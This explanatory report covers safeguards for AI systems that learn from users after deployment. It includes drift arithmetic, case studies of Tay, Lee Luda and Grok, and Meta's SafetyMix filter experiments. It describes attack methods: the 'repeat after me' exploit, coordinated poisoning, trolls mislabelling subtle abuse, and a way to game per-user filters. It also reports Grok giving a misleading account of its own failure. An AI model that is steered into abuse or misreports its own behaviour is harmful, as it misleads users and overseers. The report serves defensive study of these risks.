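# Safeguards for AI systems that learn from their users and can be steered into harm

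## How a deployed system learns from its users, and where safeguards fit

Some AI systems keep changing after release. Their developers collect conversations, ratings and corrections from users and train the system further on some of this material, or the system stores notes about its users and reads them again later. Such a system can come to suit its users in ways that no test before release would have suggested. It can also pick up insults, dangerous advice or a habit of agreeing with everyone, because it learns from bad feedback in the same way as from good. Safeguards around this process range from filters on what the system learns to switches that stop the learning altogether.

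Most such systems use a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes learning as what happens when a model updates its weights. That definition is slightly too narrow here, because a system with fixed weights can still behave differently later if it has stored information in the meantime. The broader idea is the learning loop, the cycle in which a deployed system answers users, records what they do, selects some of those records, updates itself and answers users again.

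### The loop in one chatbot

BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in 2022, is a good example because Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe the whole loop in *BlenderBot 3*, from the first message to the plan for the next version. The chatbot is old, and its quality is a poor guide to that of current systems.

When a user sends a message, the system checks it with a safety classifier (a separate model that sorts text into safe and unsafe) and a list of keywords. The chatbot then determines whether to search the internet and whether to consult its stored memories, and writes a reply. The system runs the same checks on the reply before showing it to the user. If the message or the reply fails a check, the chatbot changes the subject. The check on the reply, called an output filter, blocks a harmful answer but does not change what the system has learned.

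The system then records the conversation and the user's feedback. Every reply has a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down icon. A thumbs-down opens a short menu of reasons, such as "Off Topic" and "Rude / Inappropriate", after which the bot apologises and may ask what it should have said. Users can untick a box if they do not want Meta to keep the conversation for research. The system also saves notes during the conversation. If the user mentions that their cat is black, it may store the line "I have a black cat" and bring it up later.

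Not all recorded user data should be used for training, so a training filter decides which data the system may learn from. Shuster and colleagues divided the public into helpers, who give honest feedback, and trolls, who give false or abusive feedback, and planned to judge each person's contributions as a whole before deciding what to keep. A training filter protects the model itself. An output filter can block a reply while the model keeps getting worse, and because users never see the blocked reply, they can't give it a thumbs-down.

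The developer then uses the selected data to adjust the model's weights so that replies like the approved ones become more likely. Many systems use a reward signal, a number computed from ratings or other reactions, which the learning procedure tries to raise. This training can improve replies. In a controlled trial with paid crowdworkers, raters judged 33.2% of BlenderBot 2's replies to be good. The share was 47.0% after training on good/bad ratings and corrections to individual steps, such as a better search query.

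Meta planned to compare each new checkpoint (a saved copy of the system at one moment) with the previous ones before release, and then to publish it along with the results. The paper's title calls the learning "continual", but a footnote adds a qualification that matters for safety, which is that the model trains in successive large batches and does not update online.

### Four channels of change

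Use can alter a system through four channels, which differ in how long a change lasts and how many people it reaches.

The most direct method is to update the system's weights while people are using it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe how Lyft in 2021 deployed an algorithm that matches drivers to riders and keeps revising its estimates from the outcome of each match. It brought in more than $30 million of additional revenue a year. Lyft's engineers conceded that it is hard to trust an algorithm that can update itself, and they ran extensive experiments before the global rollout. However, a matching algorithm has a narrow job, and a completed ride is harder to fake than a thumbs-up rating.

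Retraining in batches also changes the weights, but in separate runs. *Continuous Training in Machine Learning*, a guide from the data company Snowflake, describes a workflow that starts on Monday night after a week idle and produces a candidate model some hours later. The candidate must pass an evaluation before it replaces the model in use. Because each run has identifiable inputs and produces an identifiable version, staff can record the data, keep the test results, and approve or reject the candidate. Live updating has no natural points at which to pause for these checks, so a developer who wants them must add them. The term "online learning" covers both channels, since it refers to any learning that continues while the system is in use, whether after every example or in frequent batches.

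Persistent memory does not change the model's weights. The system stores text or records from past use and reads them later, as BlenderBot 3 did with the cat and as some software agents now do with accounts of their earlier tasks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, points out in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) that an operator can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Deleting the document prevents harm only if the operator can find it before the system acts on it.

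The last channel is the current conversation. A model adapts to everything said so far, sometimes to a striking degree, but the adaptation disappears when the conversation ends. The conversation can still affect the other channels, because the system may save a summary to memory or the developer may add the transcript to later training data. Praising a chatbot does not change its weights during the chat, as Transformer notes, but it could affect them later if the transcript is used for training.

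### What widely used systems rely on in late 2026

Widely used chatbots in late 2026 combine three of these channels: batch retraining, persistent memory and the current conversation. Their weights do not change while people talk to them. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and what they look up, and that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code takes notes on users' preferences and feedback.

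No public account identifies a large AI developer that has shipped a general-purpose model whose weights change continuously from use. A 2026 opinion column in Mint says that weights stay static after release and that the laboratories have yet to ship models that learn continually, probably because of safety concerns. The forum essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* states flatly that no frontier model updates its weights this way. In December, Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) still described the models that companies use as unable to learn continuously from their staff's knowledge. None of these is a developer's own statement, and Tech.eu was profiling a start-up that sells a remedy for the gap, but the three sources agree and no firm evidence contradicts them. Outsiders cannot easily check how often the batches come, and the Oxford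 Martin AI Governance Initiative found little transparency on this point.

A few systems come close to updating live. When Elon Musk's company xAI released a test version of Grok 4.20 in February 2026, it advertised "rapid learning" and Musk asked the public for feedback. According to The News International's *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4.2 public beta with rapid learning AI model*, he promised continuous improvement but did not fully disclose how it would work. Frequent retraining in batches would fit that description as well as live updating would. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, does retrain in frequent batches. Behdin and colleagues put the cycle for its code-completion model at one and a half to two hours, and Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* gives five hours for a larger model. But Cursor's product is specialised, and most providers of large language models release a new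 one every few months.

A system can also keep changing when its main model's weights are fixed. Devotion AI Labs, the start-up that Tech.eu profiled, leaves the large model unchanged and adds a second model that keeps learning how an organisation works and rewrites prompts accordingly. Google's research design Titans keeps its core frozen but attaches a small memory module that updates its own weights in real time. A safeguard that monitors only the main model would miss changes in these added components.

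Models that change their own weights are still confined to research. In November 2026, researchers from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other American universities announced that a model with 27 billion weights had rewritten some of them without ordinary training. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that the model's score on 490 mathematics problems rose, at best, from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no edits or made edits that broke them. The model worked on graded practice problems, and no users took part. Each session started from the original weights, so the changes did not build up. Nobody had yet replicated the work.

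There is considerable pressure to let deployed systems keep learning. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel estimates that 30 to 50% of a lab's computing goes into serving users, and complains that almost none of this work improves the model, even though deployment reveals its real mistakes. He thinks ever longer conversations can't replace learning in the weights, because the stored material grows with every user and every lesson, while learning in the weights compresses it. Behdin and colleagues argue more generally that a system should never stop learning if the world is too complicated for it to master and it still receives a measurable reward. They grant that a program that has solved checkers doesn't need to keep learning.

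Others doubt that new methods are needed. Nathan Lambert, a researcher quoted by Transformer, expects that scaling up present methods will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. A simpler obstacle is what Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* calls a trust problem. It says that before a team lets a deployed model routinely change itself, the team needs good answers on poisoned data, forgetting, testing, auditing and restoring an earlier version. These requirements largely match the safeguards themselves.

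### Where steering comes from

Steering means changing a system's later behaviour through ordinary use, with or without bad intent. It does not include breaking into the developer's servers, or tricking the system into giving one bad answer without changing how it behaves afterwards. Steering has three sources, which call for different defences.

In coordinated abuse, the familiar case, many people, or a few people with many accounts, feed a system the same kind of material, as users did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. This is data poisoning when the aim is to make a system trained on the material behave badly. The large volume and often crude content make the material easier to filter. But a learning procedure normally treats agreement among many accounts as a sign that feedback is sound.

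A single determined user has less influence overall, but can still have a large influence on what the system learns about a rare topic. Suppose, for illustration, that one person supplies 500 of the 100,000 ratings in a batch, or half a percent. If only 1,000 ratings in the batch concern a rare topic, and all 500 of that person's ratings are among them, the person supplies half the ratings on that topic. With persistent memory, a user may control everything in their own store, but the harm stays with that user unless the system shares its memories or uses them when interacting with other people.

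Ordinary users are the hardest source to guard against, because they are doing nothing wrong. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users' satisfaction ratings while in use. When it refuses a request about a security flaw, the user objects that testing such flaws is their job, which is quite often true. Over thousands of exchanges, the assistant learns that people who object usually have a legitimate reason, and it refuses less and less. Because each rating was honest, a filter that looks for lies and abuse would find nothing to remove.

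Harmless use might wear a system down in a second way, even if no one rewards bad behaviour. Neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as everything else, so new learning can overwrite it too. Transformer argues that well-meaning users would probably make a constantly updating model forget its initial training eventually. Both arguments are based on known mechanisms, not on measurements of a deployed chatbot drifting this way. They leave open how fast it would happen and whether routine retraining on older material would prevent it.

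### Interlocks, and the place of each safeguard

An interlock blocks a step until a stated condition holds. For example, a microwave oven will not run until its door is closed. An alarm signals a problem but does not block anything. Much of what developers call monitoring is an alarm in this sense, and its value depends on whether somebody reads it in time and has the authority to act.

The distinction between alarms and interlocks shows that some proposals are weaker than they sound. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests drift bounds, which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version evaluators tested, and would trigger a new evaluation if it did not. The bound is an alarm if the model keeps learning and serving users during that evaluation, and an interlock if learning stops until the model passes. The same group proposes detailed logs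 of what a model has learned, which would be very useful to an investigator but would not block anything. The Illinois researchers want a person to approve every model that has edited itself, which is an interlock if unapproved models cannot be used.

Each stage of the loop has its own place for a safeguard.

| Stage | Safeguard | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Output filter | A harmful reply, on this occasion only |
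| Record | Control of persistent memory | A false or harmful note going into storage, or coming back out |
| Select | Training filter; limits on influence | Bad examples; too large a say for any one user |
| Update | Constraint; design of the reward signal | Learning that moves behaviour too far or in a forbidden direction |
| Test | Release gate | An updated system that fails its tests or lacks human approval |
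| Release and use | Kill switch; rollback | Further answers, actions or learning; continued use of a bad version |

In this table, a constraint is a limit built into the learning procedure. A release gate is the set of tests and human decisions that an updated system must pass before users get it. Rollback replaces the current system with an earlier checkpoint. A kill switch stops a system from answering, acting or learning. These three functions can be stopped separately, and a developer may well want to halt learning while the system keeps answering.

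A safeguard early in the loop has to assess millions of small items correctly, whereas one late in the loop has to assess a single large one. Tests at a release gate can reveal the combined effects of everything the system learned, including effects that no individual example would reveal, but only if someone thought to test for them. The system also has to stop changing while it is tested, which is possible when updates come in batches but not when they are live. Systems whose weights change live therefore depend more on the filter, the constraint and the kill switch.

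### A worked example of drift

How good does a safeguard have to be? Some illustrative arithmetic gives an idea; the numbers describe no real system. Let *s* be the share of a chatbot's answers that are harmful, and *q* the share of harmful examples in what it learns from. Suppose that each update keeps nine tenths of the old behaviour and takes one tenth from the new examples:

s(next) = (1 − 0.1)s + 0.1q

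If *s* starts at 0, the share after *n* updates is q(1 − 0.9ⁿ). It rises quickly at first, then levels off at *q*. We assume the developer considers one harmful answer in ten intolerable.

With no filter and *q* = 0.30, the share runs 0.030, 0.057, 0.081, 0.103. It passes 0.10 after 4 updates.

If we add a training filter with 60% recall, it catches 60% of the harmful examples. We assume that it never removes a good one. Of every 100 examples, 30 are harmful. The filter removes 18 of these and leaves 12 among the remaining 82, so *q* falls to about 0.146. The chatbot still passes 0.10, but later, after 11 updates. A filter with 80% recall leaves 6 harmful examples among 76, so *q* falls to about 0.079. Since *s* can never rise above *q*, the chatbot never reaches 0.10.

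The weaker filter only delays the drift, while the stronger one prevents it from reaching the limit. In this example, the threshold between these two outcomes is a recall of about 74%, where *q* equals 0.10. A developer who tested the weaker filter over ten updates would see the share stay below the limit and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

How much time a delay provides depends on the update schedule. Eleven updates take nearly three years if a developer releases a new version every quarter, but only 55 hours if the system updates every five hours, which leaves little time for a person to notice a problem.

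False alarms can also make a good filter fail. If the filter with 80% recall also removes 30% of the good examples, it leaves 55 examples, 6 of them harmful. Then *q* is about 0.109, and the chatbot crosses the limit at the 24th update, even though the filter catches as much harmful material as before.

The example also assumes, optimistically, that *q* stays fixed. Behdin and colleagues observe that a deployed system changes the situations it later encounters. For example, a recommender that keeps suggesting one kind of content alters what its users like. A chatbot that gives more harmful answers may likewise attract people who enjoy and reward them. Suppose that every additional 10 percentage points of harmful answers add 5 points to the harmful share of what the chatbot learns from, even after filtering. With the 80% filter and no false alarms, *s* then passes 0.10 at the 20th update and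 approaches about 0.16, even though the same recall kept it from passing 0.10 when *q* was fixed.

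## What counts as being taught to do harm: Tay, Lee Luda and Grok

The chatbot in that example gets worse because it learns from harmful material. But someone who only sees a chatbot post abuse can't tell whether it has learned anything, because it may have copied a user's words or answered a leading question without the program changing. Press reports and company statements have blamed users, at least in part, for the public failures of Microsoft's Tay, Scatter Lab's Lee Luda and xAI's Grok. The three failed for different reasons, so a safeguard against one of these failures may not prevent another.

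Users can get harmful words out of a chatbot by having it repeat them, by prompting it or by teaching it. In repeating, the chatbot outputs words a user has just given it. In prompting, something in the current conversation leads it to produce harmful words of its own, and the effect ends once that material is no longer in its context. In teaching, interactions with users make a lasting change to its weights or stored memory, which affects later conversations even if nobody brings up the harmful material again.

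A before-and-after test can detect whether users have taught a system to do harm. The tester starts a new conversation that contains none of the abusive material, asks a neutral question, and compares the replies with those the system gave before the abuse began. If they are worse, and the developer has changed nothing in the meantime, the abuse has probably had a lasting effect. To check whether the harm has spread to other users, the tester should use an account that wasn't involved in the abuse. If the system keeps a separate memory for each user, the tester has to use the abuser's account as well. Harmful words can also come from the original training data or the developer's instructions, in which case they may appear even if no user has tried to provoke them.

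### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. It was an experiment in conversation aimed at Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016) reported. On launch day Fortune (2016) wrote that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to particular people, but CNNMoney described it as one central program that picked up new language from everybody. If CNNMoney was right, abuse from one user could affect Tay's replies to everyone else.

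Users soon found that if they told Tay "repeat after me", it would post whatever they said next. Others got it to agree with hateful statements. Within a day it had posted praise of Hitler and abuse of feminists. Microsoft's staff edited some of the tweets, and users protested the editing under the hashtag #JusticeForTay. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020) reports that Microsoft took Tay offline after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

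Microsoft apologised on 25 March and promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. On 30 March, it accidentally put Tay back on Twitter while testing it. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* mentions drug-related tweets from this second appearance, and Rivas and colleagues describe Tay repeatedly telling people that they were too fast and should take a rest. Microsoft then made the account private. Evidently no technical safeguard enforced the promise, since Microsoft could break it by accident during testing.

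The apology, Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), is the main first-hand account of what went wrong. Microsoft wrote that before the launch it had built "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. It blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability, and admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack". It did not identify the vulnerability, though outsiders pointed to "repeat after me". The company also did not explain what the filters checked or whether the abuse had altered Tay's model.

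Microsoft said that it cleaned and filtered the public data behind Tay. CNNMoney inferred that this process did not cover what Tay picked up after release, which is a reasonable guess but unconfirmed. Many retellings claim that Tay had no filter. Rivas and colleagues quote Microsoft on its filtering and later write that "there was no filter in place" to decide what Tay should learn. Their statement and Microsoft's can both be true, because they may refer to different filters. Whatever output filter Tay had was too weak, since the tweets appeared in public.

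The claim that Tay learned its views is harder to assess. Copying explains only some of the worst tweets. On launch day, a reporter for MIT Technology Review teased Tay about whether it preferred Katy Perry's music to Taylor Swift's, and Tay replied with a crude sexual line about Swift that nobody in the exchange had written. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* likewise describes an account that began by parroting and later generated its own abuse. But new wording doesn't prove that users taught Tay. It could have come from the original data, which included public text and contributions from improvisational comedians, or from the reporter's mention of Swift.

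A table by Rivas and colleagues puts Tay's tweets "humans are super cool" and "i just hate everybody" about twelve and a half hours apart, although they say the decline from one to the other took minutes. Tay also addressed the two tweets to different people. A handful of tweets out of 96,000 can't establish a trend, especially when people were sharing the most shocking ones. An hourly count of abusive replies to users who had not asked for abuse would be much more informative, but Microsoft's apology doesn't include one.

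Rivas and colleagues also write that every new conversation went into Tay's database and that the model trained itself on that data. Microsoft did not confirm this. If it is true, abuse did enter Tay's training, but that would not show how much it influenced any given tweet. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* adds that a post-mortem can clarify the programming choices and the users' behaviour, but that there is a basic limit to how far anyone can interpret a machine-learning system. The evidence therefore establishes that Tay repeated users' abuse and makes it very likely that users prompted abusive replies. It is plausible that users also taught Tay to produce abuse, but nobody outside Microsoft can verify this.

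Microsoft contrasted Tay with XiaoIce, a chatbot it had released in China in 2014. It said XiaoIce had some 40 million users (Fortune had given 15 million on the social network Weibo two days earlier) and that the company had wondered whether such a chatbot would captivate people in a "radically different cultural environment". CNNMoney wrote that XiaoIce worked similarly and had run without issue. XiaoIce shows that a Microsoft chatbot could serve a very large public without a comparable scandal, but friendly use on that scale doesn't test whether a chatbot can resist a few hundred hostile users. It is also little evidence of why Tay failed, or of whether Tay's users were the problem, because the two chatbots differed in country, language, platform and audience, and Microsoft did not say whether XiaoIce learned in the same way or would repeat on command.

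Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, reject the defence that Microsoft merely overlooked one kind of attack on Tay. They argue that learning software, which they define as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions, always has this sort of vulnerability. Its developers can't know how it will behave once the public has used it, so they should expect trouble and reduce the risk before release. The authors call it reckless to release such software without a clear sense of how it might develop. They also say it is unclear whether Microsoft shut Tay down because of the tweets or the outcry about them.

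They propose that developers first test learning software only with volunteers and controlled input, and record how it changes. They want review boards like those that approve research on human subjects. They suggest that Tay might have avoided learning objectionable speech if it had assessed the credibility of the people writing to it. They consider human monitoring during the first 24 hours a minimum, arguing that it would have kept all the abuse from the public and left the attackers unsure whether they had succeeded.

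That last claim holds only if staff read every tweet before it appears. Tay averaged 100 tweets a minute. At five seconds a tweet, reading them all would have taken eight or nine people working without a break. A large company could manage that for a launch, but hardly for a permanent service.

The critique is weaker on what caused the failure. If "repeat after me" was a plain copying command, a program that learned nothing would have failed in the same way, and a fairly ordinary test might have found the fault. The argument about responsibility still holds, because Microsoft advertised Tay as a system that would learn from strangers and released it to them before knowing what they would do with it.

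### Lee Luda

There is much better evidence of where the words of Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda) came from. The South Korean start-up Scatter Lab launched Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger in December 2020, and it attracted more than 750,000 users in under a month. Users then shared screenshots of its hostile remarks about minorities. The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021) reported that when the conversation turned to lesbians, Luda replied, "I really hate them, they look disgusting". Scatter Lab suspended the service on 12 January 2021.

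South Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $93,000. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* (2021) sets out the regulator's findings that the company used private messages collected through its other apps in two ways. It trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people. It also built a response database of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, and Luda answered by selecting one of these.

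Luda's replies were sentences that real people had once sent to somebody else. A user could influence which sentence the program chose, but could not add a new one unless Scatter Lab fed the chats back into the system. Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, said that it had not yet done so. He denied that Luda was a repeat of Tay, and said that Luda would not learn from users' conversations immediately but gradually, with signals about what was acceptable. The company planned to use hostile messages as training material and apply the first results in the first quarter of 2021, but the service closed less than two weeks into that quarter.

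Other reports contradict Kim. An article from The Diplomat, copied in the AI Incident Database, describes groups of users training Luda to produce hate speech through its personalisation feature. The regulator's finding about the response database fits Kim's account better, although he had an obvious interest in denying the training, and the regulator was examining privacy, not whether users had changed the chatbot's behaviour. If Luda selected its replies from old messages, users who steered a conversation towards hatred were mostly prompting it. Personalisation may have affected which replies Luda later selected for the same user, which would be teaching on a small scale, but the reports include no before-and-after comparison that could confirm this or rule it out.

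Scatter Lab had tried to prevent such replies. Kim told Chae (*Lee Lu-da 2.0*, 2021) that the company ran a six-month pilot with some 2,000 people, then identified biased and violent keywords and banned Luda from using them. About 820,000 people eventually talked to Luda, and they found many ways around the ban.

A longer list would not have solved the problem, because "I really hate them, they look disgusting" contains no slur. A person might have written it about insects, and it becomes hate speech only when the program selects it as a comment on lesbians. Kim himself said that a sentence such as "I don't like that person" can be harmless or discriminatory depending on the context. A filter that checks each sentence on its own will miss this, whether it checks the database beforehand or the reply just before the user sees it.

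Lee reported in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* that after Luda's relaunch in October 2022, a generative model composed new sentences, so the chatbot no longer sent out messages that people had written. Scatter Lab also replaced personal details in the training data with pseudonyms and introduced a model to detect abusive users and a system of penalties for them. Kim had earlier told Chae that three people would check whether data was discriminatory. They could hardly have read a whole database of 100 million messages, since three readings of each message at five seconds apiece would take more than 400,000 hours. A company with that much data has to rely on samples or automatic classifiers for most of it.

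Scatter Lab reported that 99.56% of the new Luda's responses were safe in random samples from a trial of about three weeks, against a target of 99%. This is the company's own figure, and Lee's report gives neither the sample size nor a definition of "safe". The remaining 0.44% is about one response in 227, so someone who received 300 replies in a day would see one or two unsafe ones on average. Such heavy use was plausible, since Scatter Lab considered users with more than 300 exchanges on their first day a group worth tracking. Random samples also mainly reflect ordinary conversations, so they can't show how often a user determined to get unsafe responses would succeed.

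### Grok

Grok's failure in July 2025 is the clearest case of prompting, although users were not the only ones responsible. Grok replies to people in public threads on the social network X. On 8 July it posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", as PolitiFact (2025) reported.

A few days later xAI published a fuller explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company had updated code upstream of the chatbot, which brought old instructions back into the system prompt, the text that a developer gives the model along with each conversation. These instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to understand the tone, context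 and language of a post and reflect them in its response, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

When Grok replied in a thread, the model received the earlier posts together with an instruction to match them, so matching extremist posts meant writing something extremist. According to xAI, this reinforced leanings that users had already triggered, "including any hate speech in the same X thread". This could happen without any change to the model's weights. iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the company's statement that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

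Grok's hostility came from the text in its context and from xAI's instructions, and removing either would have weakened it. To a reader, this could easily look like learning, because Grok's own replies also appeared in the thread and it could match the hostility of one answer in the next. By contrast, users' ratings had fed into training for the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew earlier in 2025.

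Users' posts do not fully explain Grok's replies, some of which, Engadget notes, contained Nazi references that nobody had asked for. This is consistent with xAI's explanation, in which the company also blamed the old instructions for leading Grok to ignore its "core values" in order to be engaging. In his comment about compliance, Musk mainly blamed users who manipulated the chatbot. Under the company's later account, more of the responsibility falls on xAI, which had told Grok to imitate whatever it found.

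This account deserves more confidence than Microsoft's because xAI reported experiments. It identified the three lines through ablations, removing parts of the instructions and comparing the results. It also published the new system prompt on GitHub. Even so, the company was investigating itself, and its statement gives conclusions without the underlying results. Grok's own explanation deserves no weight. PolitiFact recorded that at around 6 p.m. Eastern time on 8 July, Grok attributed the posts to "an earlier model iteration", but xAI's investigation found that the model was not the cause.

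### Where a safeguard could have acted

An output filter could have blocked replies in all three cases, because it checks a reply regardless of what produced it. xAI turned to one after the damage was done. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the Grok account announced on the evening of 8 July that the company had taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts. For Tay, even a crude filter for slurs and a few names would have stopped many of the copied tweets, and removing the "repeat after me" behaviour would have stopped the copying. For Luda, the filter would have had to check the user's message and the reply together.

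A training filter would have helped Tay only to the extent that Tay was learning from its conversations. If it was, Miller and colleagues' suggestion that it judge the credibility of the people writing to it would have been a sensible place to start. A training filter could not have helped Grok, because the harmful posts affected its replies without any training. Scatter Lab could have filtered Lee Luda's response database before launch, which would have removed openly hateful messages but not those that are hateful only as replies to particular questions.

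A release gate might have caught more if it had tested the right thing. Microsoft wrote that it stress-tested Tay "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience", which is a different aim from trying to make it misbehave. Scatter Lab's pilot looked for offensive language, but it involved too few people and the remedy depended on keywords. xAI's update did not change the model, so a gate that examined only new models would have let the update through. The company also needed to test changes to instructions, by running the updated system in threads that already contained extremist posts.

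All three companies eventually stopped their chatbots, but by then Tay and Grok had each been posting for about 16 hours, far too long for a public account. Restoring an earlier checkpoint of Tay would have removed anything it had learned from its users, but it would have repeated after them just as readily. Grok's model would have behaved no better from an earlier checkpoint under the same instructions, so xAI had to remove the instructions.

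## Filtering what the system learns from

A developer can use the same classifier to filter the system's training data and its replies, but the right decision often differs between the two. Suppose a user writes an insult and labels it "unsafe". An output filter should stop a chatbot from sending that insult, but a training filter should normally keep it, because a correctly labelled insult helps the system learn to recognise insults. If the user labels the same insult "safe", the training filter should remove it or correct the label.

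Some chatbots learn by imitating what people write to them, because training on their own replies would reinforce their mistakes. An output filter checks only what the chatbot writes, so a user's abuse can enter the training data unchecked.

Filtering training data is difficult mainly because the developer rarely knows the correct label. If staff could label everything themselves, they would hardly need labels from users. The filter therefore has to compare each piece of feedback with something else, usually other people's feedback or the output of a model trained elsewhere, and either can also be wrong.

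### Checking examples and checking people

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), part of Meta's work on BlenderBot 3, compares several filters for training data. In its tests, users submit short texts, each labeled "safe" or "unsafe", and a classifier learns from them.

Their per-example filter uses cross-validation. The developer divides the examples into several parts, trains a model on all but one of them, and uses it to predict the labels in the part left out. Repeating this for each part gives every example a prediction from a model that did not train on it, which matters because a model trained on a wrong label may simply reproduce it. Where the prediction and the user's label disagree, the developer either removes the example or flips its label, then trains the final classifier on the result. Removing examples loses data,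 while flipping labels keeps the data but adds an error whenever the prediction was wrong.

A per-user filter uses the same predictions but discards everything a person submitted if the share of their labels that disagree with the predictions exceeds a threshold. Disagreeing on eight labels out of ten suggests a troll, while anyone might disagree on one. The drawback is that the filter also discards any correct labels a troll submitted. Ju and colleagues therefore also tried a combined method, which discards all data from the worst users and then applies the per-example check to everyone else's.

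They also designed a softer version called Soft PURR, short for "per-user robust removal". It gives each example *x* a score and removes those that score below a cut-off:

score(x) = a·f(x) + (1 − a)·g(the user's other examples)

Here *f(x)* is the probability that the cross-validation model assigns to the user's label. If a user labels a text safe and the model gives it a 40% chance of being unsafe, then *f* is 0.6. The function *g* is the average of *f* over everything else the same user submitted, and *a* sets how much weight the example itself gets.

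Take *a* = 0.5 and an example with *f* = 0.6. If the user's other examples average 0.2, the score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. If they average 0.9, it is 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.5, the developer would remove the example in one case and keep it in the other, although the text, the label and the model's prediction are identical. At *a* = 1, only the example counts, which gives the per-example method. At *a* = 0, only the user's record counts. (Ju and colleagues remark that *a* = 0 gives the per-example method, but this contradicts their formula.)

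The filter can also keep a bad example because the user's other examples are good. With the same settings, an example with *f* = 0.2 from a user whose other examples average 0.9 scores 0.55 and stays in. A troll could exploit this by labeling most subjects honestly and lying about only one.

### The SafetyMix experiments

Ju and colleagues tested these filters on SafetyMix, a benchmark that combines real text with simulated dishonest users. The texts came from a pool of 30,000 written by crowdworkers, half of them deliberately hard to classify. Each run used 200 training texts from roughly 20 users, about 10 texts each. Half the users were trolls, and the standard troll flipped 80% of its labels, so about 40% of all labels were wrong. The researchers then tested the classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled texts, weighting safe and unsafe texts equally so that guessing would give a 50% error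 rate.

| Users | No filter | Examples removed | Users removed | Users and examples removed | Soft PURR | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Half flip most labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Half flip most labels on hard texts | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Half label mostly at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
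| Half label everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Half label everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Half submit only subtle unsafe text, labelled safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

When all the users were helpers, the classifier misclassified 4% of examples. Label-flipping trolls raised the error rate to 31%. Removing suspect examples lowered it to 19%, and the combined method lowered it to 12%. Removing every false label, which was possible here because the researchers knew which labels were false, lowered it to 8%. The rate stayed above the original 4% because the classifier had fewer examples to learn from. The combined method reduced the error rate by 19 percentage points, compared with 23 for perfect removal.

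Ju and colleagues conclude that methods that consider the user work best. The combined method did work best in most rows of the table, but against label-flippers, discarding whole users did worse than removing single examples. Soft PURR also barely helped against people who labelled everything unsafe. A person's record seems useful mainly as a supplement to checking each example.

Shuster and colleagues point out that some members of the public may give bad labels because they don't care enough to give adequate feedback, even though they don't want to do harm. In SafetyMix, these people do less damage than malicious users because a random label is right half the time. Removing single examples handles them as well as the combined method does.

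These experiments date from 2022 and are very small. The researchers used a classifier with 128 million weights and limited the training set to 200 texts to make an otherwise easy task hard. The error rates are weak evidence of how a current system with millions of ratings would perform. The ranking of the methods may carry over better, although it also depends on how the trolls behave.

### Why subtle abuse gets through

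Filtering increased the error against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who submit only unsafe text that is hard to recognise and label all of it safe. The error was 21% without a filter and between 28% and 38% with the removal methods.

A likely reason is that the cross-validation model learns from the same corrupted data. Only 10% of the texts in the original pool are unsafe. If the helpers' 100 texts follow that proportion, they include about 10 unsafe texts with honest labels, while the trolls supply 100 unsafe texts labeled "safe". A model trained on this mixture learns to classify subtle abuse as safe, so its predictions match the trolls' labels and contradict some of the helpers' correct warnings. The per-example check's results were consistent with this. It caught only 12% of the trolls' examples, and 71% of the examples it flagged were fine.

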